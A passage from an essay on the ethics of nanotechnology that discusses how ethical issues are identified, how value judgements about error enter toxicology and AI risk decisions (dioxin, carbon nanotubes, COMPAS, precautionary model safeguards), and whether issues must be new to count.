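"Hard" also needs some qualification, because an issue is apparently accepted when people expect that it can be measured, even if nobody has measured it yet. Schulte and Salamanca-Buentello (2006) wrote in *Ethical and Scientific Issues of Nanotechnology in the Workplace* that it was scientifically unclear how nanoparticles might affect the health of exposed workers. Officials still took toxicity seriously, presumably because they expected toxicologists to be able to measure it eventually.

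### Finding issues among the people who build the technology

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, distrusted all ready-made lists of ethical issues. Someone who reads "privacy" on a list still doesn't know which device will threaten whose privacy, or which design decision could prevent it. He also thought some issues would emerge only as the research went on. *Testing ethical impact assessment for nano risk governance* (2023) offers a little evidence for his view. The project asked nanosafety experts which products or technologies raised ethical issues, and received thirteen answers. Some concerned food, which the ethics checklist being tested did not explicitly include.

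Van de Poel recommended a method that he and his colleagues had already used on a new kind of sewage treatment plant. In the new plant, the bacteria that clean the water grow in dense granules, so the plant needs less space. Zwart, van de Poel and colleagues (2006), in *A Network Approach for Distinguishing Ethical Issues in Research and Development*, described the work, which comes down to six steps:

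1. Identify the actors, meaning the people and organisations who influence decisions about the technology and deal with one another regularly. Here they were a university laboratory, an engineering firm, two funding bodies and the regional water board that hosted the pilot plant.
2. Identify other people with a stake, such as future buyers, regulators, and neighbours who might inhale droplets carrying germs.
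3. Work out each actor's role, responsibilities and aims. The laboratory wanted to publish its findings, while the firm would rather have kept its engineering knowledge to itself.
4. Ask participants what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it would be, and at what stage someone should deal with it.
5. Compare the answers, looking for disagreements, words that people use in different senses, and problems that everyone leaves to someone else.
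6. Decide which of these findings matter morally, and report them while the researchers can still change the design.

For the fourth step, the team brought ten sewage professionals together in September 2004. They named 83 issues, cut the list to 17 risks and scored each for probability and impact. The laboratory's researchers were optimistic that the plant would meet the legal limits on pollution, but the prospective users were sceptical.

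The most interesting finding was about pollutants that the law did not yet limit. Four of the five users thought researchers should deal with them during the research phase, but three of the five researchers assigned them to a phase for which researchers were not responsible. Although everybody knew about the pollution, nobody had taken responsibility for it. Listing "pollution" as an issue would not have revealed this gap. According to van de Poel, some of the issues the project raised later influenced proposals for further technical research.

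The method also has limits. Zwart and colleagues told the participants at the start that a risk was the probability of an undesirable incident or process multiplied by its impact, a definition that favours hard impacts. All ten participants worked in sewage treatment, so the neighbours were considered in the analysis but took no part in it. Van de Poel accepted that the method could neglect outsiders, and that ethicists who depend on researchers' cooperation might become less critical. He also conceded that larger questions, such as whether to ban an application, go beyond a research network.

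The sixth step also requires a standard that the first five do not provide. The team treated the risks as moral issues because human health and animal welfare were at stake, so they already had some idea of what matters. Their procedure can be used to search for issues, but it still needs a test for deciding which findings are ethical issues.

### Arguments and opinions

Bacchini (2013), in *The Newness of Nanoethics and the Consequentialist Bias*, regarded ethics as a contest between arguments for rival ethical conclusions. He therefore excluded from nanoethics any work that only describes what people think about nanotechnology or describes nanoethics itself. A survey showing that most workers fear nanotubes would be sociology, though it could supply a premise for an ethical argument, for instance that an employer should not expose people to a risk they have not accepted.

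Bacchini's test conflicts with the broader approach of Lewenstein, whose list of issues includes public opinion and the history of the field. Bacchini's test seems clearer, and it guards against treating a popular view as a correct one. But a funder who applied it strictly would fund arguments about workers' consent but not the interviews that could show whether the workers had consented.

Bacchini also thought that the debate had focused too much on risks, and that some ethical issues might have nothing to do with them. Yet he argued that consequences are hard to set aside, because judging an act by a duty or a right requires assuming that its results will stay within a known range, and nobody can assume that about nanotechnology. This may overstate the problem, since an employer who hides exposure records wrongs the workers whether or not the material proves toxic.

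### The two cases under each test

| Test | Workers exposed to nanotubes | Moral status of AI systems | Usable before the technology exists? | Can it rank issues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power in social relationships (Lewenstein) | Counts | Counts only if "power" covers power over machines | Yes, given a rough idea of who will control it | No |
| Flourishing, justice and sustainability (Sandler) | Counts, mainly as a social context issue | Counts by name, as a transformational issue | Yes for social context issues, often not for form of life issues | Only by how soon people can act |
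| Technical and social factors combined (McGinn) | Counts | Counts once people build or use such systems | Partly, since the social factors are already there | No |
| Internal and external values, ensuing and procedural issues (Godman) | Internal value; setting the limit is procedural | External value; mostly an ensuing issue | Yes for procedural issues | No, though it shows which values start with an advantage |
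| The network of developers (van de Poel) | Counts if someone raises it or the analyst notices it | The same | Once research has begun | Participants can score risks |
| Arguments for ethical conclusions (Bacchini) | Arguments count, opinion surveys do not | The same | Yes, though unknown consequences weaken the arguments | No |
| Hard impacts only (the bias that Swierstra and te Molder criticise) | Counts, once measurement seems possible | Does not count | Rarely | Only among harms that people can measure |

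The factory raises ethical issues under every test, but people using different tests would study different parts of the problem. Schulte and Salamanca-Buentello identified five situations with ethical implications for exposed workers: how scientists and employers identify and communicate the hazard, how workers come to accept the risk, which controls the employer chooses, whether there is medical screening, and how much anyone invests in research. An official who looks only for hard impacts would study the dose and the filters. Godman would add the procedure for setting the exposure limit, which she wanted to be just and open. Sandler's approach would also cover the neighbourhood around the factory. The workers' acceptance of the risk is the easiest part to miss, because a signed consent form doesn't show whether the worker had another job to go to.

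The same nanotube can also fall under several headings. *Framework for the Analysis of Nanotechnologies' Impacts and Ethical Acceptability* considers a carbon nanotube sensor in a shoe sole that helps diabetics avoid pressure sores. The nanotubes' toxicity can be classed as a health issue, a life-or-death issue or an environmental issue. The finished product also raises a privacy issue, since its data could be used to track the wearer. If an agency funds health and privacy research separately, both offices might study the sensor, or each might leave it to the other.

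The tests give more sharply different results for AI. Sandler lists the moral status of artefacts among his issues, but his underlying goal is *human* flourishing, which a wrong done to a machine might not affect. He could reply that a just society would include artefactual persons, but this assumes that the artefacts are persons. One achievement he thinks would raise transformational issues is a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge cannot distinguish its conversation from a human's. Passing that test would not establish whether the machine has experiences or interests.

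The network method would also have trouble because Zwart and colleagues counted only humans and human organisations as actors. They thought it morally dubious to equate humans with non-humans. This does not exclude concern for an AI system, just as it did not exclude animal welfare. But the system could not take part as an actor, so someone else would have to raise the question, and its developers might have a financial interest in the answer.

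A person who looks only for hard impacts would probably leave out the question of whether AI systems can be harmed, because no agreed measurement answers it and changes in how people treat machines would be soft impacts. But if such systems could suffer, and there were very many of them, the harm might be enormous. Toxicologists can reduce the uncertainty about nanotubes by testing more animals and following more workers, whereas no comparable tests would settle the question about AI, because people disagree about what would count as evidence.

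None of the tests ranks issues by how much they matter morally. Sandler comes closest to a practical ranking by noting which types of issue people can identify and act on now. Social context issues would rank high by that standard, since the faults in society already exist. Litton (2007), in *"Nanoethics"? What's New?*, recommended more directly that ethical attention should for the present concentrate on safety and environmental studies and on preparing for consequences that nobody can foresee. This would put the nanotube workers near the top. The recommendation makes sense as advice about where research was likely to help soonest, but it does not imply that the issues further down the list were less serious.

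## Whether safety questions are technical or ethical

In December 2004 the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure Network, the group of laboratories for which Lewenstein had drafted his paper, held a workshop in Atlanta on "safety and environmental issues". The organisers came from one branch of the network's management, and the people responsible for "social and ethical issues" belonged to another. Lewenstein mentions this in a footnote, where he asks, "Is a safety question an ethical question? Who decides?" His answer is mostly about the unequal bargaining between manufacturers and workers over a safety limit, and less about the work toxicologists do before the bargaining begins. If that work involves no ethical judgements, the network could reasonably leave it to a separate branch and bring in the ethicists afterwards.

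### The case for separation

Treating safety questions as technical had some justification. Toxicology takes years to learn, and a philosopher without that training cannot tell a tumour from a harmless lesion on a slide of lung tissue. Physical injury is also easier to measure than injustice. If two laboratories disagree about whether a dust scars the lungs, they can test it on more animals, but no experiment can settle who ought to own a patent. And because almost everyone agrees that scarred lungs are bad, people at a safety workshop can start work without first agreeing on a theory of justice.

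Similarly, regulators have traditionally had experts estimate the size of a risk before other people negotiate over whether and how to reduce it. Heather Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), describes this tradition and disputes its assumption that experts make their estimates without value judgements.

Philosophers of science call that assumption the value-free ideal when they treat it as a goal. Under this ideal, ethics may influence which problems scientists study and may rule out cruel or dangerous methods, but it should not influence what they infer from the evidence. The ideal is attractive in practice because it could help protect public trust in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes the 2009 "Climategate" affair, in which leaked emails led people to suspect climate scientists of following a political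 agenda. Inquiries cleared the scientists of misconduct, but the suspicion alone did much to damage public trust.

Agreeing that injury is bad settles few questions about safety. The manufacturer and the workers in a nanotube factory could agree on that and still want different exposure limits. People can also disagree about how strong the evidence of harm must be before anyone spends money on precautions, and this disagreement affects toxicologists' work.

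### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science, and not only when they choose a topic. He assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist certifying that a drug contains no lethal amount of poison should be much surer than an inspector certifying a batch of belt buckles. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

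A simple calculation shows how the judgement enters. Let p be the probability that a new material is harmful, H the loss from leaving a harmful material unrestricted, and B the loss from restricting a harmless one. Assume that a correct decision costs nothing. Restricting the material is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B. Leaving it unrestricted is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected loss is pH. Restriction is better when (1 − p)B < pH, which simplifies to:

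p > B/(B + H)

Now suppose that two regulators read the same toxicology studies and agree that p is 0.2, but value the two mistakes differently.

| | First regulator | Second regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from restricting a harmless material (B) | 10 | 50 |
| Loss from leaving a harmful one unrestricted (H) | 90 | 50 |
| Probability above which to restrict | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expected loss from restricting at p = 0.2 | 8 | 40 |
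| Expected loss from not restricting at p = 0.2 | 18 | 10 |
| Decision | Restrict | Do not restrict |

The regulators reach opposite decisions, although neither has made a mistake about toxicology. Better evidence would lead them to the same decision only if it moved p below 0.10 or above 0.50.

Real regulators have more than two options. They can require ventilation instead of banning a material, or they can wait for more tests. Valuations still matter in these choices. A perfectly reliable and immediate test would reduce the first regulator's expected loss by 8 and the second's by 10, so they would disagree slightly about how much to pay for it. The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. B might be a manufacturer's lost sales and H the illness of its workers, and someone who thinks it worse to impose a risk on people who have no say in it would give H extra weight.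 The inequalities of power that concerned Lewenstein can therefore affect the threshold as well as the negotiations.

### Could scientists report the probability and stop there?

An obvious reply is that toxicologists should supply p and leave B and H to somebody else. Jeffrey (1956) argued for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, using the example of a scientist who tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. Simply declaring the batch safe or unsafe will therefore be wrong for one of them, whereas reporting a probability lets each decide what suits the patient.

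This would justify the network's two branches rather well, with the safety branch working out p and the ethics branch arguing about B and H. Jeffrey was not fully satisfied with his view. It required a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he did not think anyone had supplied a satisfactory one. It also did not resemble ordinary science. He noted that electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

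Rudner had anticipated the reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports that p is 0.2 has also accepted the hypothesis that p is 0.2. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. By itself, Rudner's point has limited force, because uncertainty about p matters only when the range of possible values crosses someone's threshold. If the true value could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25, for example, the first regulator should still restrict the material and the second should still leave it alone.

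A better answer is that scientists have to make choices about errors long before they have a probability to report. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows this with research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given dioxin, and regulators relied heavily on the female rats' liver tumours. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the livers at least three times, and counted a different number of tumours each time: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990.

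In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they voted and called four votes out of seven a consensus. A pathologist who classifies every doubtful lesion as harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, while one who classifies them all as cancer will miss few cancers but raise more false alarms. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

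Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, because their leanings would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. It could not work fully here because most of the doubtful lesions were in the livers of rats on the two higher doses, which showed other signs of poisoning that an expert would recognise.

Interpreting the lowest dose required another choice. Rats on that dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, which might mean that a small enough amount of dioxin is safe. But there were only 50 female rats in each group. If the dose caused cancer in one rat in a hundred, each group would have an average of half an extra case, too few to detect. The same rate in a population of millions would cause tens of thousands of cancers. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as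 the United States and others that assumed the risk shrinks steadily with the dose but never disappears.

A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the scientists should disclose all this. The pathologists could publish their votes on each slide, and the toxicologists could report the risk under both assumptions. Disclosure would have removed much of the hidden judgement in the dioxin case, but Brown, in *For Values in Science*, summarises two reasons to doubt that it can remove all of it. Scientists make too many such choices to report them all. Hedging also makes a report less useful, so scientists must decide how much to hedge, which depends partly on what readers stand to lose from a vague answer. A regulator who receives two estimates of a safe dose that differ by a factor of 100 still has to ask somebody which to use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly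 concludes that scientists who advise governments must make value judgements for practical reasons.

The philosopher Isaac Levi also offered a more modest defence of value-free science, arguing that scientists can follow their profession's standards instead of weighing the consequences themselves. For example, many will treat a result as real only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Individual scientists then don't have to choose a threshold, but the profession still had to choose 5 percent. Under a stricter standard, researchers would wrongly label fewer harmless chemicals as harmful, but they would miss more harmful ones unless they also paid for bigger studies. This is often unrealistic, since Douglas puts the cost of a two-year cancer study with 200 rats at roughly $3 million.

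### What the nanotube studies found

Carbon nanotube researchers faced the same kinds of choices with much less data. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), publications on the toxicity of older or accidental fine particles, such as carbon black, outnumbered those on engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1.

Two early studies, Lam's in mice and Warheit's in rats, placed single-walled nanotubes directly into the animals' windpipes. Both found granulomas, clumps of immune cells that form around material the body cannot clear. Lam's team concluded that nanotubes that reached the lungs were much more toxic than the same weight of carbon black and could be more toxic than quartz dust, which is a serious hazard for workers. Warheit's team was more doubtful about what its result meant. The effect did not increase with the dose, and the granulomas might have come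 from delivering a clump of tangled nanotubes all at once, which is not how a factory worker would breathe them in. The teams also used different materials. Lam's team tested three kinds of nanotube with different metal residues, while 30 to 40 percent of Warheit's soot was shapeless carbon rather than nanotubes.

The soot came from DuPont. Denison (2008) reports that the company sent the EPA a "substantial risk" notice about the rat study on 10 April 2003, the year before the full study appeared in a journal. The same experiment therefore led to both an official warning and an article that questioned the result's relevance. The two are consistent because an unnecessary notice does much less harm than concealing a real hazard, so it makes sense to send one on weaker evidence than a toxicologist would want before declaring nanotubes dangerous. This supports Jeffrey's point that different actions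 require different amounts of evidence.

Later studies looked at multi-walled nanotubes, which consist of tubes nested inside one another. Some of them have dimensions like those of asbestos fibres, which cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* compares four experiments in which researchers injected them into animals:

| Team | Dose and animal | Result | Reason for caution |
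|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi | 3 milligrams per mouse, in mice missing one copy of a gene that suppresses tumours | Mesothelioma | Very high dose, unusually vulnerable mice |
| Poland | 0.05 milligrams per mouse, in ordinary mice | Long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas within a week, short ones did not | Too brief to show whether cancer would follow |
| Sakamoto | 0.24 milligrams per rat | Mesothelioma at 40 weeks | The whole dose came in one injection |
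| Muller | 2 to 20 milligrams per rat | No mesothelioma after two years | The nanotubes were under a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) long |

Differences in nanotube length explain much of the conflict between the studies. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* explains that the immune cells that normally swallow foreign particles cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres, and their repeated attempts cause inflammation. Muller's very short nanotubes would not have had this effect, so the absence of tumours in that study is weak evidence about whether long ones cause them. Toxicologists made progress on this technical question by technical means.

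Injection also bypasses the lungs, so none of these four results directly measures the risk to someone who inhales nanotubes at work. The experiments were better at showing that certain fibres could cause a disease than at showing how often they would.

### One material or many?

Knowing that length matters did not settle which nanotubes to restrict. In November 2019 ChemSec, a Swedish non-profit that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, put all carbon nanotubes on its "Substitute It Now" list. The National Law Review's *EUON Publishes Nanopinion on Addition of Carbon Nanotubes to SIN List* (2020) reports that ChemSec's toxicologist Anna Lennquist gave practical, political and scientific reasons: products often contain a mixture of types, ChemSec wanted regulators to deal with chemicals in groups, and "scientifically we could not justify where to draw a line" between more and less hazardous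 types.

In *Banning carbon nanotubes would be scientifically unjustified and damaging to innovation* (2020), Heller, Jena and colleagues objected that ChemSec had generalised from a narrow set of materials. They pointed out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency could not classify single-walled nanotubes as carcinogenic or not. They also argued that studies showing no toxicity often go unpublished, which would make nanotubes look worse than they are. They wanted ChemSec to list only the types for which there was evidence of harm, and warned that a general listing would discourage research on uses such as treating kidney disease.

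Both sides accept that nanotubes vary, and both cite toxicology. They differ mainly over whether to list a type that nobody has tested properly. ChemSec's single entry covers all types, including untested ones. Heller and colleagues, who had worked with nanotubes since the 1990s, accept that producers have to show that their materials are safe, but they object to listing a type as hazardous without evidence about that type. The two sides may also put different values on the loss from restricting something harmless. That loss can include injuries to patients as well as losses to companies, because a restriction can delay a useful treatment. Someone who wants to minimise injuries could therefore take either side, depending on how likely the treatments are to work.

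The European Union took a position in between. Its risk assessment committee accepted a German proposal to classify certain multi-walled nanotubes as substances that may cause cancer when inhaled, according to the National Law Review's *RAC Adopts Opinion on Harmonized Classification and Labeling of MWCNTs*. The Japanese industry group NBCI (2022) had wanted the EU to classify only one type, MWNT-7, and in a weaker category. The EU rule took effect on 1 May 2026. According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, it covers tubes at least 5 micrometres long, from 30 nanometres to just under 3 micrometres in diameter, and more than three times as long as they are wide.

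The limit is 5 micrometres, although immune cells have trouble only with fibres of 15 or 20. One reason for caution is that *Carcinogenicity assessment* gives a range of about 5 to 20 micrometres for the fibres that strongly induce mesothelioma. A limit of 15 would flag fewer harmless materials but might miss some dangerous ones. The numbers also resemble the World Health Organization's long-standing definition for counting airborne fibres, which suggests that convention played a part. Using a familiar definition is sensible, but as with the 5 percent rule in statistics, it means accepting a balance between two kinds of error that others chose for another purpose.

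### Error rates in AI

In AI, people usually treat discrimination as an ethical issue and dangerous capabilities as a safety issue, but both require someone to decide which kind of error is more acceptable.

The best-known dispute about discrimination concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why both claims could be true.

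Four quantities are involved. The base rate r is the share of a group that will reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the program flags. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who will *not* reoffend but whom the program flags anyway. They are related by a formula:

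FPR = [r/(1 − r)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · TPR

Suppose the program has a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of the first group will reoffend and a fifth of the second will.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (60 percent) | 300 | 120 |
| All flagged people, if 80 percent of flags are correct | 375 | 150 |
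| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15 percent | 3.75 percent |

A person in the first group who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second, although the program is equally precise in both groups and finds the same share of reoffenders. If the developer set the false positive rate at 15 percent in both groups and kept the true positive rate at 60 percent, the program would wrongly flag 120 people in the second group and correctly flag 120. Only half of its flags there would be correct, compared with 80 percent in the first group. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate, or if the program wrongly flags nobody or catches no reoffenders.

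The formula does not determine which rate should be equal, which depends partly on what happens to the people the program flags. If a judge keeps them in jail, a false positive deprives an innocent person of their freedom, which is a strong reason to care about the false positive rate. If a charity offers them job training, a false positive does little damage, and finding people in both groups who need help may matter more. The base rate also needs checking. Data on reoffending usually record new arrests, not new crimes, so the rate can differ between groups because police watch one more closely.

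When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to choose which error to risk in a safety test. The company's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

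A trial can estimate that ratio, but it cannot show what ratio is acceptable or whether to add safeguards before anyone has shown that they are needed. If Anthropic had required proof of danger first, the same results could have justified a release with weaker safeguards. The company had to compare the harm of unnecessary safeguards, which includes blocking some legitimate questions from biologists, with the harm of helping someone cause an epidemic. If the second harm is 999 times the first, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 0.001. No trial with a few dozen volunteers could distinguish a probability of 0.001 from 0.002 or zero, so it becomes reasonable to add safeguards when the danger cannot be ruled out. This is still a value judgement, made by a company with a product to sell on behalf of people who had no part in the decision.

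### What remains technical

A value judgement about errors does not change facts such as the length of a nanotube or the accuracy of a classifier. Douglas insists that wanting a hypothesis to be true is no reason to believe it, and that ethical values should only help to decide how much evidence is enough. They have no such role when the chance of error is negligible or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the field. Her example of the second case is research on the properties of atom beams.

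This boundary is hard to enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scientist who is very worried about wrongly accepting a hypothesis and therefore picks a statistical model that is likely to count against it. It can be hard to tell whether such a scientist is being prudent or has chosen the conclusion in advance. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing their methods before they see the data and then showing how the result would change under other methods. For example, pathologists could agree on how to classify doubtful lesions before they see the slides. That would make it harder to cheat, though the agreed rule would still favour one kind of error.

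Toxicologists and engineers can therefore handle much of a safety workshop like the one in Atlanta. They are the right people to find out how much dust escapes from a machine, how long the fibres are and whether a filter stops them. But they have no special authority to decide how likely harm must be before a laboratory buys the filter. The people who will breathe the dust have at least as good a claim to take part in that decision.

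## Whether an issue has to be new to count

In the 2000s, many scholars asked whether each issue raised by nanotechnology was new, and some used the answer to decide whether it belonged to nanoethics. Factories exposed workers to dangerous dust long before anyone made a nanotube. Someone could therefore accept that the exposure limit for nanotube workers is an ethical issue but deny that it belongs to nanoethics, because the ethics of asbestos already covers it.

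### Why nanoethics had to justify itself

The question of whether an issue had to be new was partly about money and academic standing. In 2003 the Canadian researchers Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer complained that there was little serious published research on the ethics of nanotechnology, and invited others to write it. Ferrari (2010), in *NanoEthics*, thinks their call focused attention on whether the subject needed its own field and which of its issues were novel. By 2007 there was a journal, *NanoEthics*, and the US government was funding two large university centres for nanotechnology in society, so researchers who wanted grants had a reason to say what existing fields had missed.

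Ferrari reports four arguments for making nanoethics a separate field. The German philosopher Armin Grunwald had collected them and rejected them all as biased. The first is that so much money had gone into nanoethics that it must have something to study. The second is that a field does not need a completely new subject. The third is that several branches of ethics could merge, as several sciences had merged to form nanotechnology. The fourth is that old issues had taken on challenging new dimensions. The first argument is certainly weak, since people can pay for research into something that doesn't exist, but the second and fourth are harder to dismiss.

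Adam Keiper doubted that nanoethics was a discipline. In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007), he pointed out that bioethics began long after medicine did, whereas nanoethics began before most of the technology it discussed existed. He thought the worry about a "nano-divide" was the 1990s worry about a "digital divide" under a new name. Even John Weckert, the editor of the journal *NanoEthics*, wrote in his first editorial that it was "not clear that the issues will be new in any interesting sense".

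Weckert supported "nanoethics", a word he and the philosopher James Moor had been using since 2003. In *What's So Special about Nanotechnology and Nanoethics?* (2006), Lin and Allhoff also defended the field against the charge that it only revisited familiar issues such as privacy. According to Shelley-Egan and De Jong, one argument for the field was that the health and environmental risks of nanomaterials needed dedicated attention.

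Patrick Lin gave further reasons in a letter replying to Keiper in The New Atlantis' *Correspondence* (2007). He argued that new technologies create "new or enhanced" dilemmas, sometimes in areas with no agreed policy. He added that ethical debate is slow, so starting too early is better than starting too late, and that the work should continue alongside the science as the facts become clearer. Keiper asked whether the world would be better if universities had employed automobile ethicists in 1900. It might have been, if they had foreseen the pollution and urban sprawl that Lin mentions, but it is hard to say whether they would have. Keiper's more serious worry was that premature ethics could lead to policies that hold back useful applications or encourage harmful ones.

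### The case against uniqueness

Fritz Allhoff, Lin's co-author, soon conceded most of the critics' point. He went through the usual list of issues and found a precedent for each. For example, nanoparticles raise the same kind of question about risk as asbestos. Tiny tracking devices likewise raise the same conflict between privacy and security as the Patriot Act, which expanded US government surveillance in 2001.

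He also argued that nanoethics could be only as coherent as the idea of nanotechnology, which he found vague. The upper limit of 100 nanometres is a convention, and nobody has a principled reason to exclude a 110-nanometre structure. The official American definition also requires "novel applications", but a baseball bat strengthened with nanotubes has the same use as any other bat.

Allhoff then considered whether nanotechnology might change old issues so much that existing ethics could not deal with them. He compared two kinds of progress. The world record for the mile fell from 4 minutes 14.4 seconds in 1913 to 3 minutes 43.1 seconds in 1999, an improvement of about 12 percent, which is too small to count as a revolution in running. The number of transistors on an Intel processor rose from 2,300 in 1971 to over 1.7 billion in 2007, which did revolutionise computing. He doubted that nanotechnology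 would improve anything as much as transistor counts had improved, and asked what its promoters would measure to show such an improvement.

This is a good reply to vague talk of revolution, but the size of a technical change is a poor measure of its moral effect. Halving the price of a sensor could matter a great deal if every employer could then afford one, while a processor with a thousand times more transistors might raise no new problem.

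Allhoff thought nanoethics lacked a distinctive moral subject, such as the vulnerability of the sick in medical ethics, but that it had a practical justification because nanotechnology would affect many people. MacDonald, in *Nanotech is Novel; the Ethical Issues Are Not*, also wanted people to pay attention to the key ethical issues and warned that hype obscures them. McGinn recommended presuming that an issue is "old ethical wine in new technological bottles" until someone shows otherwise, though he thought nanotechnology differed ethically from other technical fields in some ways.

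In *The Newness of Nanoethics and the Consequentialist Bias*, Bacchini found no good reason to think that nanotechnology raised any new ethical problem. He still considered nanoethics a new field because he thought nanotechnology would make people rethink reality and their relationship to the external world. This may be too much to expect from nanotechnology, whose early products included sunscreen. Even if he is right, the newness of the field does not help us decide whether a particular issue deserves attention.

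Christoph Rehmann-Sutter and Jackie Leach Scully objected to requiring that an issue be new. Shelley-Egan and De Jong quote them as saying that the novelty of issues is a poor "indicator of their relevance and urgency for ethical reflection", and that old questions can be good ones. Godman showed that the requirement would exclude some of the public's concerns. Members of the public wanted to know whether the companies and institutions promoting nanotechnology were trustworthy, which they could ask about any technology. "Grey goo" easily meets the requirement, and she suspected that it had received so much attention because it was both terrifying and new.

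### Three claims about novelty

People who said that nanotechnology raised "new issues" could mean at least three things:

- a *new kind of issue*, with a value, a wrong or an affected party that earlier debates did not have to consider;
- an *old issue made more severe*, because a familiar harm becomes larger or more common;
- an issue that *needs a new method*, because the existing ways of studying or controlling a harm no longer work.

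The difference matters for privacy, for example. Suppose, with invented figures, that the police spend $1,000 a day to have officers follow one person. A budget of $1 million a year pays for 1,000 days, not quite enough to follow three people all year. If a network of tiny sensors costs $1 per person per year, the same budget covers a million people.

People objected to being spied on long before there were electronics, but the wrong has become far more severe. The expense of following people used to protect almost everyone, whatever the law said. Nobody could afford mass tracking, so legislators may never have written a rule against it.

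The sensors probably require new methods too. A shop can put up a sign about its cameras, and customers who object can leave. People who encounter hundreds of sensors a day, all too small to see, can't decide whether to accept each one, so a system based on notice and consent would fail. A government might instead have to limit who can install sensors and what they can record, and its inspectors would need equipment to find the sensors.

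Allhoff could accept all this and say that people are still weighing privacy against security. But a society also protects privacy through practical rules about warrants and consent, and those can stop working while the moral theory behind them remains sound. His framework also assumes that less privacy means more security, which is often untrue. A woman hiding from a violent husband loses both privacy and security if someone steals her location records.

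The values that people use to judge a technology may also change because of it. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, doubted that nanotechnology would add to the basic questions of ethics (what people owe one another and how to live) or to the usual ways of arguing about them. But he gave the contraceptive pill as an example of a technology that helped to change morality. Dutch religious authorities warned that the pill would undermine sexual norms, and those norms did change, though most people now see this as an improvement. People who grow up surrounded by sensors might likewise expect less privacy. If a later survey found them content, researchers would have to ask whether the earlier worry was mistaken or people had merely got used to the loss.

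Much of the dispute over uniqueness depends on how specifically an issue is described. "Privacy" is an old issue, but "secret chemical analysis of a passer-by's breath" sounds new, and the same device could raise both. Godman noticed a similar problem in deciding which field an issue belongs to. Similar sensors would probably have appeared without nanotechnology, so a strict test of uniqueness would assign their effects to "sensorethics". A sensor ethicist could use the same test to assign them to information technology, and no field might take responsibility for them.

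### The novelty trap and its opposite

In 2004, the anthropologist Steve Rayner described a pattern he called the *novelty trap*. Promoters make revolutionary claims for a technology, but when other people ask about new risks, the promoters reply that it is much like what came before. Shelley-Egan and De Jong quote a 2007 description of this pattern in nanotechnology, in which promoters told investors and patent offices that the technology would create a new society, but said it was only "making things smaller and faster" when someone raised a concern.

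Keiper gives an example in which a company could gain by making a product sound less novel. Samsung sold a washing machine that released silver ions to kill bacteria, and environmentalists worried that the silver would kill useful microbes after it went down the drain. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate the machine as a pesticide because Samsung advertised that it killed germs. Samsung could have avoided regulation just by dropping the claim from its advertisements, without changing the machine or how much silver it released into the water.

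If ethical issues had to be new to count, companies could similarly dismiss an issue by calling their product ordinary. Ethicists would have an incentive to call the product new. Shelley-Egan and De Jong say that ethicists and social scientists are not immune to hype, because claims of novelty help to attract funding.

Shelley-Egan and De Jong also name the opposite mistake, the "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss a real change as a repeat of past concerns. The identical safety data sheets for graphite and nanotubes are a good example. Godman rejected novelty as a test for ethics but thought it highly relevant to risk assessment, because toxicologists need to know when old results no longer apply.

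### Computers, quantum technology and AI

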